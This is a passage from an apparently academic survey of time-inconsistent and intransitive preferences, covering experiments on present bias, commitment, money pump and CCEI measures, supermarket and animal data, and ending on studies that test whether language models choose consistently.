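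Some changes may have been errors. If we ignore differences of $1, the share of consistent students rises from 48% to 60% in the first experiment and from 42% to 56% in the second. Of the 61 inconsistent students in the first experiment, 37 became less patient and 24 more patient. Chance could explain a split this uneven, whereas a universal weakness for immediate rewards would have made nearly everyone less patient.

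Changed needs may explain part of the rest, since a student who runs out of money in week 4 has a good reason to change an answer from week 0. Twenty-five students in the first experiment took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, as someone short of cash might do. This group included 18 of the 37 who became less patient.

Doubt about payment could explain why some students were consistent but not stationary. Suppose Ben thinks there is an even chance that the experimenter will never pay any promised money, but otherwise doesn't mind waiting. He prefers $60 in hand to a 50% chance of $100. He also prefers $100 on day 40 to $60 on day 30, because both depend on the same promise. On day 0 he gives the same answers as Ana. But if the experimenter arrives with the cash on day 30, Ben will conclude that the promise was honest and still choose to wait for the $100. Of the 15 students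 who were consistent but not stationary, eight were less patient about immediate payments, as Ben is. The other seven were more patient about them, perhaps because they expected to miss classes near the end of term.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Money is an awkward reward for these experiments because people can save or borrow, so they need not spend it on the day they receive it. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, used snacks instead. They asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to each choose a free snack, which they would receive a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones included chocolate bars and crisps. When the researchers returned, they gave everyone an unannounced chance to choose again.

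Both snacks arrive at the same time, unlike Ana's payments, but the benefits of each are spread over time. Read and van Leeuwen illustrate the conflict with one option that gives 25 units of satisfaction at once and 200 later, and another that gives 100 at each time. With β at ½ and δ at 1, the first is worth 25 + 100 = 125 at the moment of choice, and the second is worth 100 + 50 = 150. When both options are still some time away, β halves all the satisfaction, so they are worth 112.5 and 100. A person with these preferences would plan to eat the apple but choose the chocolate when the time came.

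The researchers also varied hunger by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon.

| When choosing ahead | On delivery | Chose a healthy snack ahead | Switched from healthy to unhealthy | Switched from unhealthy to healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Full | Hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| Full | Full | 74% | 62% | 8% |

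The switching percentages are shares of the people who first chose that kind of snack. Mistakes alone would not make people switch so often in one direction and so rarely in the other. A change in appetite can't explain all the switching either, because it was common even among people who were equally hungry, or equally full, both times. Both choices were about which snack to eat on the same date, so the experiment tests time consistency directly.

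Hunger caused a separate inconsistency, because people's choices for the next week depended on whether they had just had lunch. Among people choosing a snack for a time when they would be full, 44% of those who were hungry when they chose asked for an unhealthy one, compared with 26% of those who were full when they chose. An observer who compared these plans with later choices without recording the time of day would mistake some effects of hunger for effects of delay.

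The experiment cannot rule out that people gave the more respectable answer when a stranger asked about next week. The earlier choice was not binding, so people could say they would eat an apple and still choose something else later.

### Work chosen a week ahead

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, gave people a stronger reason to plan honestly. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks of dull tasks that each took a little under a minute, such as copying rows of random Greek letters or completing lines in Tetris. Anyone who finished everything received $100 in the last week, so participants chose when to work but not how much to earn.

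In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five different rates of exchange. At one rate, for example, each task in week 2 saved half a task in week 3. In week 2 they divided the tasks again, without seeing their earlier answers. The experimenters then picked one of these decisions at random for the participant to carry out, with a 10% chance that it came from week 1 and a 90% chance that it came from week 2. Everyone also had to do a few minutes of work each week, so postponing the other tasks did not save anyone the trouble of logging on.

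The main analysis covers 80 participants. They assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they planned ahead, but 24.1 when week 2 arrived, which corresponds to a β of about 0.89. The same people divided cash payments between dates three weeks apart, and those choices gave a β of about 0.99, which the researchers could not distinguish from 1. *Working over Time*, the article published in 2015, reports the same contrast between work and money.

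A person's present bias for work did not predict their present bias for money (the correlation was −0.05). Someone who always takes the earlier payment may therefore be able to keep to a work schedule, and an observer cannot assume that one β describes all of a person's choices.

Halevy doubts that the contrast comes from the difference between work and money. Participants planned their work in a laboratory but revised the plan online, and the two decisions had different chances of being carried out. People treat certain and uncertain consequences differently, so the unequal chances alone could have produced a reversal. Halevy notes that in a later replication with equal chances, the difference between planned and revised work was significant only at high rates of exchange.

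More recent evidence suggests that uncertainty matters, but that removing it makes present bias stronger. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, both two days in advance and when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when a decision's consequence was certain as well as immediate. Experiments that carry out only one of many decisions, picked at random, may therefore underestimate how strongly an immediate and certain reward tempts people.

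### Paying for commitment

When people want to restrict their own future choices, it is evidence that they expect to be tempted. New information and changing needs don't explain this wish, because both are reasons to keep options open.

In week 4, after participants had tried the tasks, Augenblick and colleagues let them choose whether their advance plan for the next round would have a 10% or a 90% chance of counting. The choice was free, and 47 of the 80 chose 90%. That split is weak evidence by itself, since coin tosses would produce one at least this uneven about one time in seven. But those who chose the 90% commitment had earlier cut their planned week 2 work by an average of 3.6 tasks when the time came, compared with 0.9 among the others, a difference that present bias would predict.

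The link also weakens several other explanations. Finding the tasks harder than expected, or making mistakes, would not lead participants to ask for commitment. Lack of time is also an unlikely explanation, because participants made their later decisions about eight hours before the deadline on average. The reversals were fairly stable too. Participants who moved work into the future in the first round were 58% more likely than others to do so in the second.

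When commitment cost 25 cents, however, 91% of participants preferred to stay flexible. Their reluctance to pay is less surprising given that the 3.6 tasks at stake represent about three minutes of work.

In a field experiment reported in *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) offered workers contracts that penalised low output without paying anything extra for high output. A worker who cared only about pay and flexibility would never choose such a contract, but some did, and it increased their output. Workers also produced more as payday approached. Those whose effort rose most towards payday also responded most to the contracts, and this link grew stronger with experience, as it would if workers were learning about their own self-control problems.

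People can commit themselves in less obvious ways. Laibson's 1997 article analyses a consumer who holds an asset that takes one period to sell. The delay prevents the consumer from spending the money on impulse. But an observer must rule out ordinary reasons for holding such an asset, such as a higher rate of return, before concluding that someone holds it as a commitment.

Refusing commitment does not show that a person is consistent, because people who do not expect to change their minds have no reason to commit. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) show that agents with time-consistent preferences can look present-biased. If their patience varies at random and they are too optimistic about it, they can behave just like present-biased agents who are unaware of their bias. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know what the agents expected as well as what they chose.

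### Cycles on a single day

The people in the examples so far have had an orderly ranking each day, but some experiments suggest that choices between payments on different dates can form cycles even within one session. Roelofsma and Read (2000), in *Intransitive intertemporal choice*, explain such cycles with a version of the threshold rule from Tversky's gambles, in which people take the larger payment if the difference in money is big enough and the earlier one otherwise.

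Suppose the threshold is $1.50, and the options are $7 in one week, $8 in two weeks and $9 in three weeks. The person prefers $7 to $8 and $8 to $9, because each difference is below the threshold and the smaller payment comes sooner. But $9 exceeds $7 by $2, which is above the threshold, so the person prefers $9 to $7.

Scholten and Read, in *Discounting by Intervals*, suggest another cause. They propose that the rate at which people discount depends on the interval between the two payments they are comparing, and not only on how far away the payments are. People tend to discount more steeply over short intervals. For example, someone might multiply the later amount by 0.8 when the payments are ten days apart, but by 0.7 when they are 20 days apart. Discounting twice at the ten-day rate would give 0.64. This person's choices among three payments form a cycle:

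- $100 today beats $120 in ten days, because 120 × 0.8 = 96.
- $120 in ten days beats $145 in 20 days, because 145 × 0.8 = 116.
- $145 in 20 days beats $100 today, because 145 × 0.7 = 101.5.

Ana's formula cannot produce this pattern, because it gives each payment its own value regardless of the alternative.

The evidence for such cycles has the same weakness as early evidence from gambles. Scholten (2017) reports in *Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference* that earlier studies using a model of this kind asked people each question only once and often pooled many people's answers. When other researchers repeated the questions and analysed individuals separately, they rarely found intransitive preferences. Cycles within a single day may therefore be less common than the first experiments suggested.

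### Records without plans

Outside the laboratory, an observer usually sees what people did but not what they had planned. If Ana intends to wait for the $100 and then takes $60 on day 30, the record contains only the $60. A consistently impatient person would leave the same record. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, point out that these records omit the defining feature of inconsistency like Ana's, which is a plan that someone fails to carry out.

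Laura Blow, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford nevertheless designed a test for present bias that uses one record of spending over time for each consumer. The test assumes that consumers know about their bias and take it into account. It checks whether some β, δ and utility function satisfy the equations that describe how such a consumer would balance spending between periods. For ordinary consumers, a record that satisfies equations of this kind always fits the model. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that this is not true for present-biased consumers, so the test accepts some records that no such consumer would produce.

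Some price patterns also make the test impossible to fail. If a consumer buys something in each of three periods, and prices fall from each period to the next but proportionally more the first time, every possible record of purchases passes. A pass is then no evidence for the model, as with many of the Spanish households.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid make more progress by assuming that the observer sees the same person choose from several sets of options. The person's early and late choices may follow different rankings. The observer looks for cycles in the revealed rankings, much as a test of SARP does for a single ranking. The test depends on whether the person foresees the later choice. A naive person picks the first step of a plan they expect to complete, whereas a sophisticated person picks the first step that leads to the best result given what they will do next. The same early choice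 can therefore reveal different preferences, depending on what the person expected to do later.

### When traders compete

Ana lost $13 because she dealt with only one trader. If several traders competed for her business, each would have a reason to offer the same swaps for a lower fee. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) uses this idea to show that competitive markets can protect people with inconsistent preferences from money pumps.

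*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) gives an example with three days of consumption. A consumer starts with 3 units of goods for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. Her satisfaction each day is the logarithm of what she consumes, and on any day she gives each later day half the weight of the current one. On day 1 she wants equal amounts for days 2 and 3, because she gives both the same weight. On day 2 she wants twice as much for that day as for day 3, which she didn't foresee on day 1.

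| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader offers terms just good enough for her to accept each time, and she ends up with less on every day. Competing traders exchange goods for different days at a one-to-one rate. She changes her mind just as before, but ends up with her original amounts.

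Laibson and Yariv prove that in a competitive market, no series of trades can leave such consumers with strictly less than they started with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The result requires that satisfaction from one day's consumption does not depend on consumption on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives an alternative condition that prevents a money pump in a market. Trading costs weaken this protection. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) conclude that when trading is costly, losing loops are plausible only if people misjudge what they will do later, as Ana did.

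Trades can leave a consumer worse off even without a money pump. Laibson also considers a consumer who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units to consume on days 1, 2 and 3, and trades in a competitive market until she has 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, but by her day 1 preferences the new amounts are worse, because she gave up too much day 3 consumption. She is also worse off on day 2, when she has less to look forward to, and on day 3, when she has less to consume. She may still make the first trade willingly, because it gives her 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and she expects to keep those amounts.

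*How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* judges such markets more favourably. It argues that competition gives people the greatest possible opportunity to get what they want at each time, and treats the trades as voluntary exchanges between a person's earlier and later selves. Even if this is right, the consumer in Laibson's example may have been better off without the market, since she would have preferred her original amounts on all three days.

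People with inconsistent preferences may never lose money by trading in a circle if the market is competitive. Laibson and Yariv therefore propose looking at what people consume instead, and extend the Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference (SARP) to choices over time to test whether their consumption fits the standard model.

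## Records of purchases at changing prices

Tests of consumption use only a list of what someone bought and the prices at the time, without a trader or a statement of plans. Economists have applied them to supermarket shopping and to investments in laboratory experiments. Most people fail, usually by a small margin, and nearly everyone who fails has at least one pair of purchases that are inconsistent with each other.

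### Finding a contradiction

An analyst can test a record by drawing a dot for each purchase and an arrow from one purchase to another whenever the shopper could have afforded the second basket when she bought the first. The arrow is strict if the second basket would have cost less than the first at the same prices. The record fails the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if some route along the arrows returns to its starting point and includes a strict arrow.

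To avoid following every route, the economist Hal Varian suggested using Warshall's algorithm, which treats each purchase in turn as a stopover. If arrows lead from purchase 1 to the stopover and from the stopover to purchase 2, the algorithm adds an arrow from 1 to 2. Once every purchase has served as a stopover, an arrow directly joins any two purchases connected by a chain, however long. The record fails if a chain leads from one purchase to another and an original strict arrow leads directly from the second back to the first. For 50 purchases, this takes about 50³, or 125,000, simple steps.

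### Measuring its size

A pass-or-fail test treats a one-cent slip like a serious contradiction. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed, allows for some slack. Choose a number e between 0 and 1, and keep the arrow from purchase s to purchase t only if

e × (amount spent on s) ≥ cost of basket t at the prices of s.

The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example with bread, cheese and fruit, the shopper spent $8 each week and passed over a basket that cost $6. Each arrow is therefore strict when 8e is more than 6. At e = 0.75 all three become ties, so the CCEI is 0.75.

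Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed measuring a cycle by the money a trader could make from it. Suppose a trader starts with basket X. In week 1 he sells X to the shopper for $8 and buys Y for $6. In week 2 he sells her Y for $8 and buys Z for $6, and in week 3 he sells her Z for $8 and buys X for $6. He has X again and $6 more. For a cycle of n purchases, the money pump index is

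Σ [cost of basket k − cost of basket k+1, both at the prices of k] / Σ [cost of basket k at the prices of k],

where basket n+1 is the first basket again. In the example this is (2 + 2 + 2)/24, or 0.25.

The trader is imaginary, and the shopper never agreed to any loop of trades. Even if he existed, she would pay the same prices for the same baskets. His profit is the $6 she could have saved by buying Y in week 1, Z in week 2 and X in week 3, for $18 instead of $24.

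The index counts only cycles in which the trader never loses money on a step. To explain why, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, describe a shopper who buys one unit of each of two goods when they cost $1 each, and two units of each when they cost $2 each. A trader who swapped the baskets would lose $2 on the first occasion and make $4 on the second. But the goods might be festive foods, which the shopper might reasonably want more of during a holiday. Her purchases satisfy GARP, because the larger basket would have cost $4 on the first occasion, when she spent only $2.

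Two other measures capture how much of the record an analyst would have to ignore. Houtman and Maks use the smallest number of purchases that must be discarded to make the rest consistent. Dean and Martin's minimum cost index assigns each arrow a cost and finds the lowest total cost of removing enough arrows to break every cycle. In the table, an arrow's cost is the money the shopper would have saved by taking the other basket, as a share of her total spending. The last column shows the results if bread costs $2.96 instead of $2 in week 3, so that X costs $7.92 that week and the saving shrinks to 8 cents.

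| Measure | Original prices | Dearer bread in week 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Purchases to discard | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Minimum cost index | 0.083 | 0.003 |
| Money pump index | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The contradiction is very small by the CCEI and the minimum cost index, because both measures break a cycle at the link with the smallest saving, however large the other savings are. If bread cost $3, the saving in week 3 would be zero. The record would still fail GARP, because two of the arrows would remain strict, but its CCEI would be 1. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases with a CCEI of 1 and a money pump index as close to 1 as one likes.

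### Supermarket shoppers

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. Checkout scanners recorded about 103,000 purchases, mostly of food such as cereal, coffee, eggs and ice cream. The researchers combined the different sizes of each brand and added up each household's purchases over four weeks, partly to reduce the effect of stocking up. This left 26 observations per household, which form 325 pairs.

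Of the 494 households, 395 contradicted themselves in at least one pair. These households typically did so in only two of their 325 pairs, and the contradictions were small. The money pump index averaged about 6%, or roughly $13 for a household that spent the average $213 a month on food. Poorer households had a higher index, but differences by education were not statistically significant.

Errors in the recorded prices could explain contradictions of this size. The researchers used shelf prices, but 14% of purchases were at other prices, mainly because of coupons. They assumed that each household had consistent preferences at the true prices and that an extra dollar was always worth the same to it. Under these assumptions, the price errors limit how large the trader's apparent profit can be. Coupon discounts had a standard deviation of about 1.1 cents per unit, and with errors of that size,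 no contradiction was statistically significant. About 5% of the contradictions would have been significant if the errors had been only a fifth as large.

Echenique and colleagues conclude that their data do not reject consistent preferences, which is weaker than showing that the households had them. The test compares each profit with the most that price errors could produce, so it will often pass a household whose preferences are inconsistent.

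### Too many cycles to count

A household can have several cycles, each with its own index, and Echenique and colleagues summarise these indices by their mean or median. Because 26 observations allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, they checked only those with up to four purchases. Finding out whether a record contains a cycle is easy, but Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that computing the mean index over all cycles is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large record.

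Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates the mean by sampling. The method puts the 26 periods in a random order. It then treats every pair of periods as a possible cycle, along with every longer run of neighbouring periods, linking the last period back to the first. Each ordering gives 625 possible cycles, and the method keeps those that violate GARP. Every pair appears in every ordering, but a particular cycle of three appears in only three orderings out of 650, so the method gives longer cycles more weight to make up for their rarity.

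For the 396 households that violated GARP, the sampled mean was 6.07%, compared with 6.10% when Kader counted only cycles of up to four purchases, so ignoring longer cycles seems to bias the result very little. But a particular cycle of six appears in fewer than one ordering in a million, and Kader drew only about 1,200 orderings for most households. If a household had a few long cycles, the sample would almost certainly miss them.

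A method from Smeulders and colleagues provides a separate check by finding the smallest and largest index among a household's cycles of any length. The smallest averaged 3.4% and the largest 9.4%, so the average of the true means must lie between these values. For 75 households the smallest and largest were equal, which means all of a household's cycles had the same index. Kader's estimates match the exact values for these households, but estimates from any sample of cycles would too.

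Averages can also be misleading when cycles overlap. Lanier and colleagues describe a record of three purchases with four cycles, which would earn a trader $2, $2, $1 and $1, a mean of $1.50. A slight change to one basket removes the two $1 cycles and raises the mean to $2, even though the record is now more consistent.

Kader reports that in 2026 Caradonna proposed counting only independent cycles. This avoids treating a cycle as extra evidence when other cycles already imply it. Suppose each of three purchases contradicts both of the others, so that arrows of revealed preference run both ways between every two purchases. The record then contains five cycles: three pairs, and the triangle in each direction. The three pairs together contain every arrow, so subtracting one triangle from them leaves the other, and only four of the cycles are independent.

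### In pairs or only in longer chains

An agent whose purchases are consistent in every pair but inconsistent as a whole would satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) and violate the generalized axiom (GARP). Echenique and colleagues found one such household. They counted 395 households with inconsistent pairs of purchases, and 396 when they included cycles of three and four purchases.

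Supermarket prices, like those the Spanish households in the earlier section faced, may not allow many hidden cycles, but an experimenter can choose prices that do. *Ever since Ellsberg*, by Dembo, Kariv, Polisson and Quah, analyses an experiment that Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. In it, 154 people each made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget among three accounts, which is enough accounts for hidden cycles to be possible. Only one account would pay out, depending on which of three events happened. Participants knew that one event had a probability of one third, but not how the other two shared the remaining two thirds. A computer drew new prices at random for each decision, and each participant was paid for one decision chosen at random.

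Only 20 people were perfectly consistent. Each of the other 134 made at least one pair of choices that contradicted each other, so no one satisfied WARP while violating GARP.

| Number per person | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pairs | 4 | 16 | 21 |
| Cycles of any length | 10 | 111,506 | 9,057,541 |
| Cycles with no contradictory pair inside them | 0 | 2 | 6 |

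A raw count of cycles is a poor measure of severity because a few contradictory pairs can combine with other choices to form millions of cycles. The median CCEI was about 0.96, and all but four people had the same CCEI whether the researchers removed every cycle or only the contradictory pairs. The results were similar in an experiment with 168 people who knew that all three events were equally likely.

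*Ever since Ellsberg* interprets contradictory pairs as a sign of incomplete preferences, because a shopper with fixed, complete preferences would never produce one. But such a shopper would also produce them if they made mistakes. The 25 people who had at least one cycle without a contradictory pair inside it are the best candidates for cyclic preferences like the apartment hunter's. Both kinds of contradiction would also be produced by someone who weighs several criteria and sometimes makes mistakes, or by someone with a single ranking who makes mistakes more often. The experiment did not repeat the same budgets to tell these two apart.

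Consistency is also a modest standard, because any stable taste, however strange, satisfies GARP. In this experiment, a sensible person should treat the two accounts with unknown probabilities alike and prefer a better chance of the larger payment. Only one of the 154 people made choices that fully fit a ranking with these properties.

Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, looked for longer cycles in the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households during 2015. A household buys only a few products on any day, so 98% of the prices were missing. The researchers filled the gaps 1,000 times with prices drawn at random from other purchases of the same product. For each set of prices, they calculated one efficiency score, equivalent to the CCEI, from pairs alone and another from cycles of every length. The two scores differed in an average of 7.7% of the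 draws. The paper calls this "the rate of violations due to transitivity", but it is a share of draws, not of violations. It leaves out any longer cycle that does not lower the score, and it counts a tiny difference as much as a large one.

Crawford and Pless compare their figure with the 2.39% that Cherchye and colleagues reported for Britain, but the two numbers measure different things. The British figure is the share of triples of price lists that would have allowed a hidden cycle, whatever people bought. Like the others, the Danish result shows that longer chains rarely change the score once an analyst has dealt with the contradictory pairs.

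### Budgets that rarely cross

A shopper can contradict herself only if each of two baskets was affordable when she bought the other. If her income doubles and prices stay the same, her new budget contains everything in the old one, so she can spend all of her budget however she likes on both occasions without contradicting herself. In surveys where incomes vary much more than prices, most pairs of budgets are like this, so a lack of contradictions is weak evidence that preferences are consistent.

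Economists call a test's ability to detect inconsistency its power. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring power by how often a person who chose at random would fail the test. Echenique and colleagues applied this measure to their households' budgets by dividing each household's spending at random among the products. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real households.

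This strange result probably comes from the large number of products. Someone who spreads money at random over hundreds of products buys a little of almost everything, so each basket's cost at other prices depends mainly on the general price level. It is therefore unlikely that each of two such baskets would have cost less than the other when the other was bought. Real households buy a few products at a time, so they can contradict themselves more easily. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random choice is a poor standard for judging a test's power, because it can look very close to consistent choice. They see no obvious alternative, since there are many ways to be inconsistent.

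The same person can also pass or fail depending on the prices. *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2022) describes a hypothetical shopper who has two sets of tastes and uses a different one on each of two occasions. With one set she spends 98% of her budget on good 2, and with the other she spends 98% on good 3. On the first occasion, good 3 costs a tenth as much as each of the other two goods. If good 2 is the cheap one on the second occasion, her CCEI is about 0.2, but if good 1 is the cheap one, she passes. Both designs use the same three prices in a different order, so simulated random choices may not show that one design detects her inconsistency much better than the other.

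### Changing tastes, shared households and grouped goods

Crawford and Pless point out that purchases alone cannot show whether a household that fails the test spent its money badly or changed its tastes.

Echenique and colleagues looked for changing tastes in purchases of ice cream, which sells best in summer. If seasonal tastes caused the contradictions, the contradictions should be larger between summer and winter than between two seasons with ordinary demand. Instead, the index averaged 1.5% for contradictions between summer and winter and 2.2% for those between spring and winter. However, grocery prices tend to fall when demand peaks. A household that buys more ice cream when it is cheap looks consistent even if its tastes have also changed, so these lower prices could hide a seasonal effect.

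Most records come from households, which may contain several people with different tastes. If two partners take turns shopping, their joint record can contain contradictory pairs of purchases even if each partner is consistent. If three people vote, their majority choices can form a cycle, as Condorcet discovered. But the evidence does not show that larger households are less consistent. They had a lower money pump index in the American data, and Dean and Martin found households with several members to be more consistent than single people. Crawford and Pless found no significant difference. Larger households may simply buy a more regular mix of goods, so these results do not show that family members agree.

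Analysts also decide which purchases to include and how to group them. Echenique and colleagues studied only food, so they assumed that other purchases affect a household's food choices only by changing how much money is left for food. A family that buys a barbecue and then wants more sausages breaks this assumption without being inconsistent. Grouping products can also hide inconsistent choices among them. In the ice cream comparison, the researchers used only two groups, ice cream and all other food, and with two goods every cycle must include a contradictory pair of purchases.

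Crawford and Pless treated every barcode as a separate product and every shopping day as a separate choice. The average efficiency score was 0.51, compared with 0.97 or more in earlier supermarket studies that had combined products and pooled purchases over a month. They interpret their score to mean that the average household wasted almost half its budget. They also found that people who reported more stress or financial worry scored slightly higher, and suggest that worry makes shoppers more attentive.

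Part of the gap between 0.51 and 0.97 comes from having about five times as many observations per household, because extra observations can only add contradictions. The missing prices may explain another part. People buy more of a product when it is discounted, so prices taken from purchases include too many discounts. Using these prices to fill in the missing ones may make households appear to have turned down discounts that did not exist.

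### What a score of 0.8 means

Many researchers say that a shopper with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20% of her money. Echenique objects that waste means paying more than necessary to achieve something, and it is unclear what that something would be. It cannot be utility in the usual sense, because no utility function fits an inconsistent record.

In an example based on Echenique's, a shopper spends $10 on each of two occasions. On the first she could have bought the second basket for $5, and on the second she could have bought the first basket for $8, so her choices contradict each other. Her critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears once her second budget shrinks to $8. But if she had swapped the two purchases, she would have paid $13 for both baskets instead of $20, a saving of 35%.

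Echenique recommends a more careful description, taken from Polisson and Quah. If the CCEI is 0.8, there is a utility function by which the shopper could not have bought a better basket for 20% less at any of her purchases. The index measures how closely some utility function can fit her purchases, not how much money she wasted.

The CCEI can also fail to show which of two people is more consistent. Echenique gives an example in which Alice and Bob have the same two sets of tastes. Alice uses one of them in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8 at the example's prices. In another example, a shopper whose two sets of tastes are further apart gets a higher CCEI than one whose tastes are closer. Echenique notes that the money pump index has this problem too.

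There is also no natural threshold for a good score. Varian suggested 0.95, one minus the usual 5% significance level, but admitted he chose it for "sentimental reasons". A single unusual purchase can produce a low score, and the score depends on the budgets a person happened to face. Echenique recommends that researchers report several measures and explain the strengths and weaknesses of each.

Lanier and colleagues define "waste" exactly, as the most a trader could earn from the whole record without losing money on any occasion. A computer can calculate this amount quickly. In one of their examples, four purchases contain three contradictory pairs, worth $4, $5 and $4. The $5 pair shares a purchase with each of the others, so the trader earns more by ignoring it and taking $8 from the two $4 pairs.

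They prove that the trader's maximum profit equals the shopper's smallest waste under any utility function. Her waste under a given function is her actual spending minus the least she could have spent to reach the same total utility over all occasions, without spending more on any occasion than she did. For the shopper with bread, cheese and fruit, the smallest waste is $6 out of $24. But the calculation adds up utility from different occasions, so it assumes that a gain in one week can make up for a loss in another, which GARP does not require.

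## Tests on animals and language models

A shopper can explain an odd purchase, but with an animal, an observer can only watch what it does. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can describe their values, but *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these descriptions do not predict the models' later judgments. Researchers must therefore infer the preferences of both animals and models from their choices. They can, however, control the conditions more closely than they can with people. They can raise genetically identical worms on the same food, or ask a model a question when it has no memory of the previous one.

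### Birds and monkeys

*Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (Waite, 2001) reports that these food-hoarding birds made intransitive choices between pairs of options. One option seemed to be worth less to the birds when they compared it with a second option than with a third. Waite explores how a generally beneficial way of choosing could produce this pattern. Sharoni Shafir had found intransitive preferences in some honeybees in 1994, using artificial flowers.

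Bateson (2002) noted that the few tests of rationality in animals had all found violations. This doesn't show that most animals are inconsistent, because researchers may pick options likely to produce violations, as Tversky did with his gambles. Wasson and colleagues cite later studies that found transitive mate choice in fruit flies and convict cichlid fish.

An animal's needs also change between trials, which can produce a false cycle just as a person's changing tastes can. A bird may take risks for a large reward when it is hungry but refuse them when it is full. Varying the order of the tests prevents hunger from affecting one pair of options more than the others, but the record then combines choices made under different rankings.

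Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos reported in 2006 that capuchin monkeys could learn to trade tokens for food. When the researchers changed prices and the number of tokens, the monkeys adjusted their purchases much as economic theory predicts. An observer can test these purchases for contradictions just as they would test a shopper's.

The monkeys were less consistent with gambles. They preferred an experimenter who showed them one piece of food and sometimes added another to an experimenter who showed them two pieces and sometimes took one away, even when both gave the same amount on average.

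### Nematode worms

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) tested a microscopic worm with only 302 neurons. They held each worm between two streams of liquid that carried different bacteria, one of which makes worms grow faster. The worm could move its head into either stream, and electrodes recorded the contractions of its throat as it fed.

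These contractions worked like money, because a worm that used one on the first food could not use it on the second. Diluting a food worked like raising its price, since the worm then needed more contractions to swallow the same number of bacteria. Worms preferred the more nutritious food when both were equally dense, but ate mostly the other once the researchers diluted the better one enough.

The experiment used seven combinations of prices and 203 worms, about half of which had already tried both foods. Average choices satisfied GARP both for these worms and for the rest. Each worm faced only one combination, for 12 minutes, so that it would not fill up and change its preferences. This also meant that the experiment could not test whether any individual worm chose consistently. Averaging is less of a problem here than with people, because these worms have the same genes and grow up in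 the same conditions. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* notes that this makes their behaviour more alike, though individual differences remain.

The test was also easy to pass, as Katzen and colleagues calculated that worms choosing at random would have passed 87% of the time. They fitted a curve to their data and used it to predict choices on 11 other budgets, where random choices would pass only 6% of the time. They estimated that the worms would have at least a 98% chance of passing, but they did not test any worms on those budgets. The estimate also accounted only for uncertainty about the group averages, and individual worms vary more than averages do.

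Even a stricter test of this kind could not have found a hidden cycle. There were only two foods, so any inconsistency would have included a contradictory pair.

The same species seems less consistent when it chooses between smells. Katzen and colleagues note that its preferences between pairs of attractive odours are generally transitive, but with many exceptions. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces irrational choices in these worms to processes within single sensory neurons. If this is right, an animal can be inconsistent without weighing several criteria, because the inconsistency can begin in how it senses the options.

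### Three studies of language models

Three studies from 2026 tested whether language models choose consistently. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked models which of two questions they would rather answer, then made them answer the one they chose. Buchanan and Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered models pairs of investments. Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two acts was morally worse.

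| Study | Models | Comparisons for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of work tasks |
| Buchanan and Foster | 12, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma | For the seven models with public weights, 540 pairs forming 180 triples, each pair in both orders |
| Wasson and colleagues | 5: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast | 126 pairs of acts, each pair in both orders |

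Wang and colleagues used 200 questions in ten categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgments. They sorted the questions into 20 groups of ten, with one from each category, and compared every pair within a group, so any inconsistency within a group must appear in at least one of its 120 triples. Models that scored higher on a general index of ability tended to have a smaller share of triples that formed cycles (the correlation was −0.67).

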